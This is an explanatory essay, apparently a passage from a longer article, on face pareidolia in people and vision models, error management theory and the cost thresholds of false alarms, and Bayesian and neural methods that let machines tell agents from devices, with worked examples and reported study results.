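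Hamilton and colleagues write that training on animal faces closed around half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That is right for the larger network, but the figure for the smaller one was less than a third. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to spot animals as well as one another, and they cite evidence that rhesus macaques look longer at images of objects with illusory faces. However, *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* describes the evidence from other species as mixed, with more recent work suggesting that the illusion is specific to humans. The training result shows that a detector trained on animal faces responds to more face-like objects than one trained on human faces, but it can't show why people came to see faces in so many things.

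### When illusory faces are most likely

Hamilton and colleagues also wanted to know why people don't see faces in every textured surface. One of their two mathematical models divides a face into four regions, one each for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. The regions pass as a face only if each contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three. The model scatters features of every kind at random, with an average of λ of each kind per region.

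Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such scattering, a region contains exactly one feature of a given kind with probability λe^(−λ) and none with probability e^(−λ). One region is therefore right with probability λe^(−λ) × e^(−3λ), or λe^(−4λ). For all four regions:

P(face) = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This probability is greatest, at about 1 in 14,000, when λ is 1/4, so that each region contains one feature on average, counting all four kinds. It falls to about 1 in 356,000 when λ is 0.05 and to about 1 in 8.9 million when λ is 1. A blank wall has too few features to make a face, while gravel has enough but nearly always has extra ones in the wrong places.

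The model assumes that features occur independently and equally often, that the regions are the same size, and that one stray feature stops a pattern from counting as a face. In real objects, features often don't occur independently. The two slots of an outlet, for example, come as a pair because a designer put them there.

The other model treats an image as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a random strength. A face appears when every pattern has roughly the strength that a face template requires. For one pattern, the probability density of a match is

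exp(−a² / 2(σ² + γ²)) / √(2π(σ² + γ²))

where a is the strength the template needs, σ is how much the strength varies between random images, and γ is how far it can be off before the result stops looking like a face. The value is greatest when σ² + γ² equals a². With less variation the pattern rarely becomes strong enough, and with more it usually misses by too much. The model multiplies these values together on the assumption that the patterns are independent, so each additional pattern that has to match makes a face less likely.

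Both models predict that illusory faces are most common in images of medium complexity. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues had 14 people count the faces they saw in random noise at nine levels of fineness. Both the people and the detectors found the most faces at a middle level. The models had not predicted where this peak would be, and the researchers fitted the second model to people's answers only afterwards. Almost any theory would predict few faces in a nearly uniform image, so the drop at the fine end is more informative, because response times suggest that people were still looking for faces there.

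### Faces in nothing

*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used the same collection to study how models classify illusory faces. Each model assigned a region of a photograph to one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The six models were ViT, which is trained only to classify images; two sizes of CLIP, which matches images to text; and LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which answer questions about images. All are small or several years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's largest models.

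The researchers first looked at 3,408 regions that the annotator had labelled as non-human faces. In the main test, they described the first four categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face", and the last as "none of the above". LLaVA-1.5 labelled 56% of these regions human, Qwen2-VL 51% and the larger CLIP 45%. The rate was 15% for the smaller CLIP and about 5% each for SmolVLM and ViT.

These rates depend on the labels of one person, who judged about 25% of the faces in the collection to be human-like. But other evidence also indicates that most illusory faces don't look human. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, observers described 21% of the faces they found as human and 44% as those of other mammals.

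It is harder to say whether "human" is a mistake. When a model gives this label to an outlet, the label might only indicate a resemblance, as it would coming from a person. But resemblance can't explain a "human" label for a picture with nothing face-like in it. Chen and colleagues therefore made three controls from each of 400 of the photographs: a piece of the background, the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. Experiments on people use similar controls. For example, *Early ERPs dissociate subjectively nonconscious low- and high-level face processing* reports an early brain response that distinguishes faces from both scrambled faces and blank ovals.

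The table shows how often each model answered "human", in per cent.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| CLIP (larger) | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| CLIP (smaller) | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

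LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL label the face-like regions human at similar rates, but only LLaVA-1.5 responds to the face. Its rate drops sharply when the face-like arrangement is gone. Qwen2-VL labels the background human as often as the face-like regions, and it labels every plain patch human. When asked to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person each time, typically standing in a room with a white wall and a window. It gave the same description without an image.

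SmolVLM resembles LLaVA-1.5 more than its low rate of "human" labels suggests. If face-like regions count as signal and backgrounds as noise, d′ is about 1.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.1 for SmolVLM, though SmolVLM's figure rests on a single background that it labelled human. The two models are about equally good at distinguishing face-like regions from backgrounds, but SmolVLM answers "human" far less readily. It can still recognise people, and labelled 93% of real faces human. However, a low rate does not prove that a model discriminates well. YOLOv8, an object detector tested for comparison, reported a person in about 6% of the face-like regions and just as often in the backgrounds.

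The smaller CLIP model labelled only 71% of real faces human, a lower share than for shuffled regions. The edges of the tiles don't explain this, because the model also labelled 84% of blurred regions human.

### Sensitive detection and default answers

A model may therefore answer "human" often because it is sensitive to face-like arrangements, or because it gives that answer by default whether or not such an arrangement is present. Chen and colleagues found that changing the wording of the categories could switch a model between these two behaviours. When they reduced the categories to single words, such as "human" and "animal", LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of face-like regions and 17% of backgrounds human. When they widened "human" to include any "human-like face pattern", it labelled about 96% of the regions and almost all of the controls human.

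CLIP did better when the researchers gave each category four descriptions and described "other" by things it might contain, such as a texture or household objects without a face. Both CLIP models stopped labelling plain patches human and gave that label more often to face-like regions than to any of the three controls. Describing "other" only as "not a face" had the opposite effect on the smaller model, which labelled 86% of plain patches human. CLIP picks whichever description best matches an image, and "not a face" doesn't describe what a plain patch looks like.

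An invented example shows how a poor alternative can inflate the probability of a face. Suppose that a grey patch has a probability of 0.02 under "human face" and 0.01 under each of "animal", "cartoon" and "alien", while "none of the above" is so vague that it gets no weight. With equal priors, "human face" gets a probability of 40%, although the patch looks almost nothing like one. If the list also includes "plain surface", under which the patch has a probability of 0.95, "human face" drops to 2%, even though the evidence for it is the same.

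The better descriptions reduced CLIP's errors but did not eliminate them. The larger model still labelled 58% of regions "human" after another kind of scrambling, which kept the regions' coarse and fine detail but destroyed the layout of that detail. The researchers had also rewritten the descriptions of all the categories at once, including "human", so the improvement can't be attributed to the new description of "other" alone.

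Training can also produce a response that doesn't depend on the input. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, gave image models pure white noise and found that their internal features still formed smooth waves or grids. Like Qwen2-VL's imaginary person, these patterns come from the model and not the picture, though they are not faces. They stayed strong through the last layer only in models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a task that rewards strong expectations about what is missing. People led to expect faces or letters report seeing them in about a third of pure-noise images.

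The two sources of "human" answers need different fixes. If a sensitive detector raises too many false alarms, its users can require stronger evidence before it reports a person, though it will then miss more real people. A stricter threshold would probably not help the smaller CLIP model, because it might reject real faces before shuffled ones, so that model needs better alternatives to choose from.

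The same check applies to agent explanations in general. Suppose an AI reads a company's server logs and blames an intruder for half of all crashes. Its operators could remove the suspicious logins from the logs and run the AI again. If it blames intruders far less often, it was relying on those logins, and the operators can decide how suspicious a login must be before the AI blames an intruder. If it blames intruders just as often, they should check whether it has considered causes that don't involve an agent, such as a full disk.

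## When false alarms are worth their cost

The level of suspicion at which an AI should blame an intruder for a login depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The strongest argument for an agent bias also starts from this harm. Katatrepsis' blog post *Evolution of superstition* (2011) gives the usual example. An early human on the savannah hears a rustle in the bushes, which could be a lion or the wind. Running from the wind wastes a little energy, but ignoring a lion is fatal. Someone who always assumes a lion will be wrong most of the time, but will probably live longer than someone who waits for better evidence.

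In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) turned this reasoning into a general theory of bias. They argued that if one kind of error regularly did our ancestors more harm than the other, natural selection should have favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often. Engineers design fire alarms on the same principle. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every real fire will also go off when someone burns toast, and people accept this because a missed fire is so much worse. Such a bias can increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they do.

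The theory supports a bias towards explanations that involve danger, and it supports a bias towards agents only where agents are the main danger. Haselton and Buss developed it to explain how men and women judge each other's intentions. They predicted, for example, that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting an insincere man used to harm a woman more than doubting a sincere one. Willard and Russell-Wilks explain that HADD's supporters applied this reasoning to agents. It makes sense for lions, but a hiker who hears stones shifting on the slope above should also run on slight evidence, even though a rockslide is not an agent.

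### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an agent is present, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. Someone who flees pays C_FA if there is no agent, so fleeing costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. Staying costs p × C_miss on average. Fleeing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

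p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Running from a real lion takes energy too, but the formula still works if each cost stands for how much worse the wrong response is than the right one in the same situation.

Suppose that 2% of rustles come from a lion, a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1/101, or about 1%, so it is the better choice here. In 1,000 rustles, always fleeing produces 980 false alarms and 980 units of harm, while always staying produces 20 misses and 2,000 units of harm. Always fleeing therefore does about half as much harm, even though it produces 49 times as many errors.

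If the loss from a false alarm rises to 5, perhaps because fleeing means abandoning a meal, the threshold becomes 5/105, or about 4.8%, and the right choice is to stay. Over a thousand rustles, always fleeing would lead to a total loss of 4,900, while the total for always staying would still be 2,000.

A learner that has inflated its belief from 2% to 50% does as well as an accurate one while false alarms do little harm, because both flee. When false alarms become more harmful, the accurate learner stays, but the other still flees because 50% is far above the 4.8% threshold for fleeing. It then loses more than twice as much on average as it would by staying.

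Cautious behaviour can be sensible even when a miss is only somewhat worse than a false alarm. The threshold for acting is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 33% when a miss is twice as bad, 9% when it is ten times as bad and 1% when it is a hundred times as bad. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that the first small difference in harm between the two errors often matters more than any later increase in it.

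### Cautious choices and distorted beliefs

McKay and Efferson's main objection to error management theory is that it does not distinguish between two kinds of bias. People have a behavioural bias if they make one type of error more often than the other. They have a cognitive bias if their beliefs depart systematically from what Bayesian inference would give them on the same evidence. A behavioural bias is justified when one error is worse than the other, but someone with accurate beliefs who knows how bad each error is will already behave that way. In their example, a man needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman in a bar. If he knows that his chance is 2%, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time without any false belief about his appeal.

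McKay and Efferson trace the confusion between belief and behavior partly to Haselton and Nettle (2006), who define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who runs from a rustle in case it is a lion believes there is a lion. Haselton and Nettle's paper, *The Paranoid Optimist*, also says that when something noisy is approaching, it is better to expect it too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get out of the way early.

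Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of distorted belief. Someone who runs from every rustle may overestimate how common lions are or how much harm they do, or may judge both correctly. McKay and Efferson make the same point about coughing. Many coughs clear nothing harmful from the lungs, but a cough takes little effort and disease can do serious harm, so we need not attribute the unnecessary coughs to a misjudgment of the threat.

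In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to separate the two kinds of bias in an experiment with 670 people in Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that blue was twice as likely. Before guessing, each saw a private clue that was right 60% of the time. Both errors cost the same amount of money in some sessions, while in others guessing blue when the state was red cost twice as much as the opposite error.

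The threshold formula shows what someone with accurate beliefs should do. A red clue raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue clue lowers it to 25%. With equal costs, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so they should guess blue whatever the clue. With unequal costs, the threshold is 33%, so they should follow the clue. Participants were not perfectly consistent, but they moved strongly in the right direction, with red guesses rising from 16.9% under equal costs to 58.8% under unequal costs.

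The researchers also tried to trigger HADD. In some sessions, the instructions said that "we" would hand out rewards and punishments in the red state, instead of saying that the participant's income would rise or fall. If a hint of an unseen agent distorts people's beliefs, they should have guessed red more often. The wording had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against HADD because, as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge, a small change of wording may not activate such a bias. Costs had a much clearer effect, which required no distorted beliefs.

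### When a biased belief could help

McKay and Efferson do allow one defense of distorted beliefs. If a mind cannot form accurate beliefs, or if forming them would take too many resources, then beliefs that err in the safer direction may be the best it can manage.

*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) argues that an animal rarely knows how likely or how harmful each error is, and that working this out on the spot would take time and effort. A biased belief may be faster to use and take less energy to maintain. It may also be easier to evolve, because natural selection builds on what an animal already has and cannot pass through a worse design to reach a better one.

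Suppose an animal can act only on whatever seems more likely than not. If it correctly put the chance of a lion at 2%, it would ignore the threat. But if its perception multiplied the odds of a lion by 100, it would treat 2% as 67% and flee. In general, multiplying the odds by C_miss / C_FA and then acting above 50% leads to exactly the same choices as combining an accurate belief with the cost threshold, so the animal doesn't need to calculate costs. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar result from a model of overconfidence, in which biased individuals decided as well as fully informed ones while using much less information.

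The shortcut fails when costs change. If a false alarm now costs 5, the right multiplier is 20, which would raise a 2% probability to 29% and the animal would stay put, but an animal that still multiplies by 100 will run. Johnson and colleagues call this a mismatch and expect many human biases to cause harm today because the costs of errors have changed since those biases evolved.

The number of decisions that depend on the belief also matters. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* describes how cockroaches escape from toads by detecting the gust of air from the toad's head as it strikes. The gust triggers running, so the cockroach needs only the right threshold for running. A person who is 67% sure of a lion may also wake the neighbours, move the camp and refuse to fetch water. Each of these actions has its own downsides and would need its own multiplier, but the person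 has only one belief about the lion, and an accurate probability works for all of them.

Learning to tell lions from wind is often more useful than a bias towards either answer. In the mathematical model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best amount of bias depends on the difference between the harms of the two errors, while the best amount of effort to put into telling agents from non-agents depends on their sum. Both also depend on how often agents are present. If fleeing means losing a week's food and staying may mean death, a hunter has good reason to learn what lions sound like. Leaning further towards "lion" would reduce the risk of staying near a lion but make the hunter flee from wind more often.

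### Two models of useful mistakes

In 2009, the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko also published a model of how such mistakes could arise without a distorted mind. In their model, an animal can respond to an event that sometimes signals a predator. Responding has a downside, but failing to respond to a real predator is much worse. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, gives the example of a mouse that dives underground when it hears a rustle because it cannot tell a cat in the grass from wind in the trees.

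In a made-up example, the mouse hears 100 rustles, ten from the grass and ninety from the trees, and a cat is behind two of those in the grass. If the mouse can't tell the sounds apart and being caught is 100 times as bad as diving, it should dive at every rustle, because the average risk of 2% is above the 1% threshold. If it could tell them apart, it would dive only at the rustles in the grass and avoid ninety dives.

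According to Johnson and colleagues, Foster and Kokko found that selection favours such errors when the association between the two events is moderate. If noises hardly ever signal a predator, animals do better to ignore them, and if they nearly always do, hiding is seldom a mistake. Foster and Kokko concluded that superstitious behaviour is an inevitable part of adaptive behaviour in all organisms. They deliberately made no assumptions about what animals believe, so the model applies even to bacteria. For the same reason, it cannot show that selection favours distorted beliefs, since a mouse that correctly put the chance of a predator at 2% would hide just as often.

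Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt's 2011 model adds learning. It uses a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays a known amount. In Katatrepsis's version, each 25-cent bet on this arm returns 30 cents. The other arm might pay more or less. On each turn the player can exploit (choose the arm that looks better so far) or explore (choose the arm that will reveal more). Abbott and Sherratt worked out the best strategy for players with different prior beliefs and different numbers of turns. They counted a player as superstitious if the player chose the less profitable arm.

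Even the best strategy sometimes led to superstition, because exploring cost money and a few turns could be misleading. Superstition was more likely when it was cheap compared with its apparent benefits, and when the player's prior already favoured it. The effect of extra turns depended on that prior. Mills explains that more turns make a believer in a lucky charm more likely to discover that it does not work, but may give a doubter enough lucky coincidences to start believing in it. Katatrepsis reports that more time makes superstition less likely, without mentioning that it can have the opposite effect on doubters.

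These players hold the best beliefs they can, given a limited number of turns, and some are still wrong. The model therefore explains false beliefs without assuming that the mind is built to distort beliefs. It may also explain why a false belief in predators could last. Someone who runs from every rustle never sees what made it, so they miss the exploration that would correct the belief.

Further evidence can often correct a detector that really is biased. Efferson and colleagues also built a model in which people misread clues without realising it, and found that beliefs consistently moved away from the truth only if the bias was strong. Suppose no agent is present and a listener assumes each independent clue is right 60% of the time. Without bias, 40% of the clues would seem to point to an agent. If a weak bias raises that share to 45%, most clues still point the right way, and over many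 clues the listener will come to doubt that anyone is there. If a strong bias raises it to 70%, the listener will become more confident that an agent is there as clues accumulate.

### Whether the asymmetry carries over to AI

In alignment, the argument is that overlooking an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. This is clearly right in some cases. A delivery robot that brakes for a mannequin loses a few seconds, while one that mistakes a child for a mannequin may kill the child. The argument is also plausible for a hidden AI system powerful enough to do lasting harm. Johnson and colleagues note that the logic of error management applies to machines as well as animals. But which error is worse depends on the task. If a program that suspends bank accounts raises a false alarm, an innocent person may be unable to pay the rent, while overlooking a small fraud may cost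 the bank very little.

Biased belief is harder to defend in AI than in animals, because a program can store a probability separately from the harm each kind of error would do. Its operators can then adjust the harm values without distorting the probability. Engineers can still introduce the bias by accident. If they train a classifier with a standard loss function (cross-entropy) but weight real intruders a hundred times as heavily as innocent users, the odds it learns to report will be about a hundred times too high. Like the animal's bias, this output combines likelihood and harm in one number. This is safe if the engineers know about the multiplier and use the output for only one decision, but another program that treats the output as a probability will overestimate the chance that a user is an intruder.

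A single AI system may make the same kind of decision millions of times. If costs simply add up, this repetition alone does not change the threshold, because the total costs of false alarms and misses grow together. In an invented example, a company has ten million logins a day, of which a hundred come from intruders. Its AI flags 90% of the intruders and 1% of everyone else, producing 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If missing an intruder costs 10,000 times as much as checking an innocent login, checking every alarm is well worth it, even though fewer than one in a thousand is real. Problems arise when false alarms make one another harder to handle.

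But if the security team can check only a thousand alarms a day and picks them at random, it will catch about one intruder. The calculation holds only if the team checks every alarm, which it can't do when there are so many. The team would do much better if the AI gave an accurate probability that each login was an intrusion, so that the team could check the most suspicious ones first. More false alarms may also lead the team to take alarms less seriously, so each false alarm would do more harm than the last.

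Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas nervous night guards are startled by different noises on different nights. If a harmless software update makes ordinary logins look strange, a thousand copies might all react to it and lock out customers everywhere on the same morning. This could get worse if the copies read one another's reports. Efferson and colleagues let participants see earlier guesses. Where unequal costs had left red and blue about equally attractive, guesses within each group became more alike, and different groups drifted towards different colours. An early mistake can spread this way even among people who are reasoning well, because each takes the others' choices as evidence.

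A different difficulty arises when one error is treated as vastly worse than the other. Johnson and colleagues count Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if they wrongly disbelieve, as an early example of error management. If an AI's designers decide that missing a hostile agent would be a billion times worse than a false alarm, the system will raise the alarm whenever it puts the probability of such an agent above about one in a billion. Hardly any ordinary evidence could push the probability below that, so the system would raise the alarm whatever it observed, which would make the alarm useless.

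Other agents can also cause false alarms on purpose if they know what sets off a detector and can imitate it. Johnson and colleagues describe work by the biologist R. Haven Wiley, who found that animals may do best to remain easy to deceive if ignoring a genuine signal would harm them more than being deceived. This "adaptive gullibility", as Wiley called it, is beneficial only while deception is rare enough or does little enough harm, and an attacker can change both. An intruder could set off thousands of alarms with failed logins on one server, and use a stolen password on another while the security team is busy checking the alarms.

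## Ways to build a learner that favours agents

Some researchers want AI to favour agents even where overlooking one would do no great harm. Dobrev (2020), in *Language for Description of Worlds*, observes that people suspect a human, an animal or a deity behind almost every event, and recommends that AI "look for agents everywhere" too. His example is a program that explores a chessboard one square at a time. When the black pieces start moving, the program could suppose that after each of its own moves the board turns round, a piece moves, and the board turns back. A second player is a simpler explanation. Dobrev adds that the agent need not be real, as long as the description of the world that includes it works.

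Favouring agent explanations is reasonable if the goal is only prediction. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people play an "employee" who chooses whether to work or shirk while an "employer" chooses whether to inspect. The researchers told participants that the employer was a real person, but it was a program that adapted to their choices. The participants' play fitted a model in which they anticipated how their own choices would influence the employer. They were wrong to think the employer was a person, but it still made sense to treat it as an opponent because it adapted much as a person would. Three language models also earned more when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which was about what people earned.

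But Dobrev also wants AI to sort agents into friends and foes and exchange favours with them, and an agent that doesn't exist can't return a favour. A fisherman who believes an angry god sends the November storms may predict them quite well, but he will waste any fish he offers to the god.

One proposal from an online discussion of alignment is to give an AI a built-in bias towards recognising needs and goals in other systems, including systems unlike people. The AI would adopt those goals as its own provisional objectives and keep revising them. The proposal's author expects this to be safer than trying to define all human preferences in advance. However, it would make mistaking other things for agents more harmful, because the AI would spend some of its effort on every imaginary agent, perhaps at the expense of a real one.

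Developmental psychology offers a different reason. Long before they can talk, infants expect other people to have goals. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that machines need a similar understanding of agents to achieve human-like common sense.

### Agents and Devices

A learner can favour agents because of its prior, the hypotheses it considers, its threshold for reporting an agent, or its training data. The effect of each is easiest to see in a learner that starts out neutral, such as the one Orseau and colleagues designed. It uses a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, and it starts with a probability of one half each for "agent" and "device".

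Neither of these is a single hypothesis, so the learner averages over many devices and many goals:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, device d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(outputs | inputs, agent with goal u)

The weights w_d and w_u are the shares of prior probability that the learner gives to each device and each goal, and each set adds up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

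A goal that fits perfectly but had a weight of one in a million therefore adds only a millionth of its fit to M_g.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each agent hypothesis is that the triangle wants to reach a particular balloon. At each step, the agent makes one of the best available moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Because the agent's error rate is unknown, the learner averages over all values of ε.

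Each device is a set of reflexes, so its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which could be a wall, a balloon of any of the four colours, or nothing. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible sets of reflexes.

Fortunately, both averages reduce to counting. Under the device hypothesis, the probability of a move is

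(times the system has made this move in this situation + 1) / (times it has been in this situation + 4)

For an agent with a given goal, the probability that the next move is one of the best is

(best moves so far + 1) / (all moves so far + 2)

If several moves are equally good, they share this probability equally, and the remaining moves share the rest.

In an invented example, a system is on an open floor with a red balloon three cells to its right and three up, and a blue balloon three cells to its left and three down. The system's last move was to the right. It now moves right three times and up three times, and reaches the red balloon.

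If it wants the red balloon, all six moves are among the best. Their probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, which multiply to 1/7. For the first three steps, up would have been just as good as right, so we halve the result three times and get 1/56. If it wants the blue balloon, all six moves are mistakes, and the same method gives 1/448. The learner also considers agents that nearly always choose badly, which keeps this number from being even smaller. With two equally weighted goals, M_g is the average of 1/56 and 1/448, or about 1/100.

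For a device, the three moves to the right have probabilities of 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6. The next move, upwards in a situation where it has always moved right before, has a probability of 1/7. The last two moves each have a probability of 1/4 because they happen in new situations, first with an empty cell ahead and then with the red balloon ahead. The product, M_d, is 1/2,240. The behaviour therefore favours an agent by 22.5 to 1, and the probability of an agent is about 96%.

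Now suppose the system goes around a small square twice, moving right, up, left and down. Whichever balloon we assume it wants, half of its moves are mistakes, and M_g is 1/161,280. A device needs only four reflexes, one for each corner. Each reflex operates twice, with probabilities of 1/4 and then 2/5, so M_d is (1/10)⁴, or 1/10,000. This time the behaviour favours a device by about 16 to 1.

The table gives Orseau and colleagues' results. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better fit. A gap of 2.3 means the path is about ten times as probable under one explanation as under the other.

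| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

An inefficient agent can still be recognised as an agent. The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple set of reflexes was unlikely to get there.

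The results depend on which goals and devices the learner considers. The only goals it considered were balloons, so it never compared "it wants to stay near the wall" with the reflex of turning at walls. Neither a goal nor a device explained the random path well, but the learner has no third option, so its 92% means only that a device fitted better than a goal.

### Changing the prior

The most direct way to make this learner favour agents is to multiply the prior odds of an agent by some number K. Each bit of evidence against an agent halves the odds, so it takes log₂ K bits to cancel the multiplier. If K is 1,024 (2¹⁰), it takes ten bits.

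In the small-square example, the neutral learner favours a device by about 2 to 1 after one lap, 16 to 1 after two, 308 to 1 after three and 9,555 to 1 after four. A learner with a multiplier of 1,024 still puts the probability of an agent at 98% after two laps and 77% after three, and drops it to about 10% only after the fourth. The delay is short because each lap is strong evidence. If each clue were only 1.1 times more probable under the device explanation than under the agent explanation, cancelling the multiplier would take 73 independent clues.

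Sometimes no amount of watching will correct the bias. A learner that gives devices a prior probability of zero will never conclude that something is a device. Watching also doesn't help when both explanations predict the same behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern, though changing a system's surroundings may reveal a difference, as it did with the thermostat wired to an air conditioner. A learner may also apply its multiplier afresh to every new case. Learning that the wind tore last week's sack then won't correct its judgement of this week's sack unless it also revises its estimate of how often animals are responsible.

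A less obvious problem arises when the learner allows any goal that a computer program could express. One such goal is to do exactly what a certain rule prescribes. An agent with this goal behaves just like a device that follows the rule, and describing the agent takes only a fixed number of extra bits, perhaps 50. If each extra bit halves a description's weight, the evidence for the device over agents can never exceed about 50 bits, however long the learner watches. No amount of observation could then overcome a multiplier larger than 2⁵⁰ in favour of agents.

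An agent bias can also get into the prior by accident. Orseau and colleagues considered weighting devices by their running time as well as by the length of their descriptions. This would penalise a device for the computation it uses to plan its route, but it would not penalise an agent hypothesis for planning, because the learner does that computation itself when it works out the best moves. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which makes a goal that takes ten bits to describe 1,024 times less probable than before.

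### Leaving out the devices

Inverse reinforcement learning and the closely related method of inverse planning usually have no device hypotheses at all. They treat the system as a planner that makes some mistakes, and a common formula for this is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total gain it can expect from that action, judged by its own goal. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions over worse ones.

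For example, suppose a sack of seed is worth 3 to a fox, a bin is worth 2, and the fox can raid only one. If β is 0, the fox chooses at random and raids the sack half the time. If β is 1, the odds in favour of the sack are e to 1, so the fox raids it 73% of the time. If β is 5, the fox raids the sack more than 99% of the time. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes equally often.

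A very low β can indicate that there is no agent only if the thing being observed moves at random, and most devices don't. If the wind always rolls a plastic pot towards the fence, the pot's movement is very predictable, so a learner with no concept of wind will conclude that the pot wants to reach the fence and is fairly good at getting there.

Adding more kinds of agent can have a similar effect to removing devices. When Orseau and colleagues considered only agents that stick to one goal, the path towards one balloon and then another favoured a device by about a trillion to one. When they also allowed agents that change goals, the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. This seems the right answer here, partly because the learner gives each change of goal a low prior probability. Otherwise, the learner could mistake a pot in shifting winds for an agent that keeps changing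 its goal.

The assumption of an agent can also be part of a neural network's training objective. Muppidi (2025), in *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, trained a model to find agents in video without telling it which shapes were agents or what they were doing. The model divides each frame into "slots", each of which is meant to represent one thing in the scene. It then tries to explain how each slot changes by an action that it can't observe. For slot i, training maximises

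E_q[log p(s′ᵢ | aᵢ, s)] − KL(q(aᵢ | sᵢ, s′ᵢ) ‖ p(aᵢ | sᵢ))

where s is the current state of all the slots, sᵢ and s′ᵢ are slot i's states before and after the change, and aᵢ is the hidden action. The distribution q is the model's guess about the action, given both states. The first term rewards the model if this guess helps it to predict the next state. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the guess departs from what the model would have expected that thing to do. The model therefore does best by finding actions that both explain the movement and fit a consistent policy.

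Muppidi's model predicted agents' actions and goals better than earlier models in three video games. In another test, Muppidi showed the model an agent jumping over an obstacle to reach a goal, then removed the obstacle. The model correctly predicted that the agent would go straight to the goal, although it had never been shown this. Adding the objective when training game-playing agents improved their final performance by 7.6%.

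These results show that the bias helps when agents are present. But because the objective requires an action to account for every change, the learner would presumably assign a "policy" of rolling to a ball that rolls down a slope. To avoid this, a designer could let the learner attribute each change to either a physical cause or an action, whichever fits better.

### Tests based on infants

Muppidi borrowed the obstacle test from research on infants. In a 1995 experiment, 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they were surprised if the small circle still jumped. In another experiment, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached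 right for the ball, which suggests that they had expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

Gandhi and colleagues turned findings like these into a benchmark for machines. Each episode has eight short animations in which simple shapes move around a grid, followed by a test animation that a viewer who understood the shapes' goals would find either expected or surprising. The benchmark covers five expectations:

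- An agent prefers a particular object, wherever that object is.
- Another agent need not share this preference.
- An agent may settle for a different object if it can't reach the one it prefers.
- It fetches a key only when a locked barrier is in its way.
- It takes an efficient path.

The benchmark includes some checks against attributing too much. For example, infants who have seen a shape take detours when nothing is in its way don't expect it to move efficiently later, and a machine shouldn't either.

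The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested in 2021 did not reason as infants do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presented a model that starts with the assumption that shapes have goals and preferences. These results are too old to be good evidence about current models, but they illustrate why built-in knowledge of agents is appealing.

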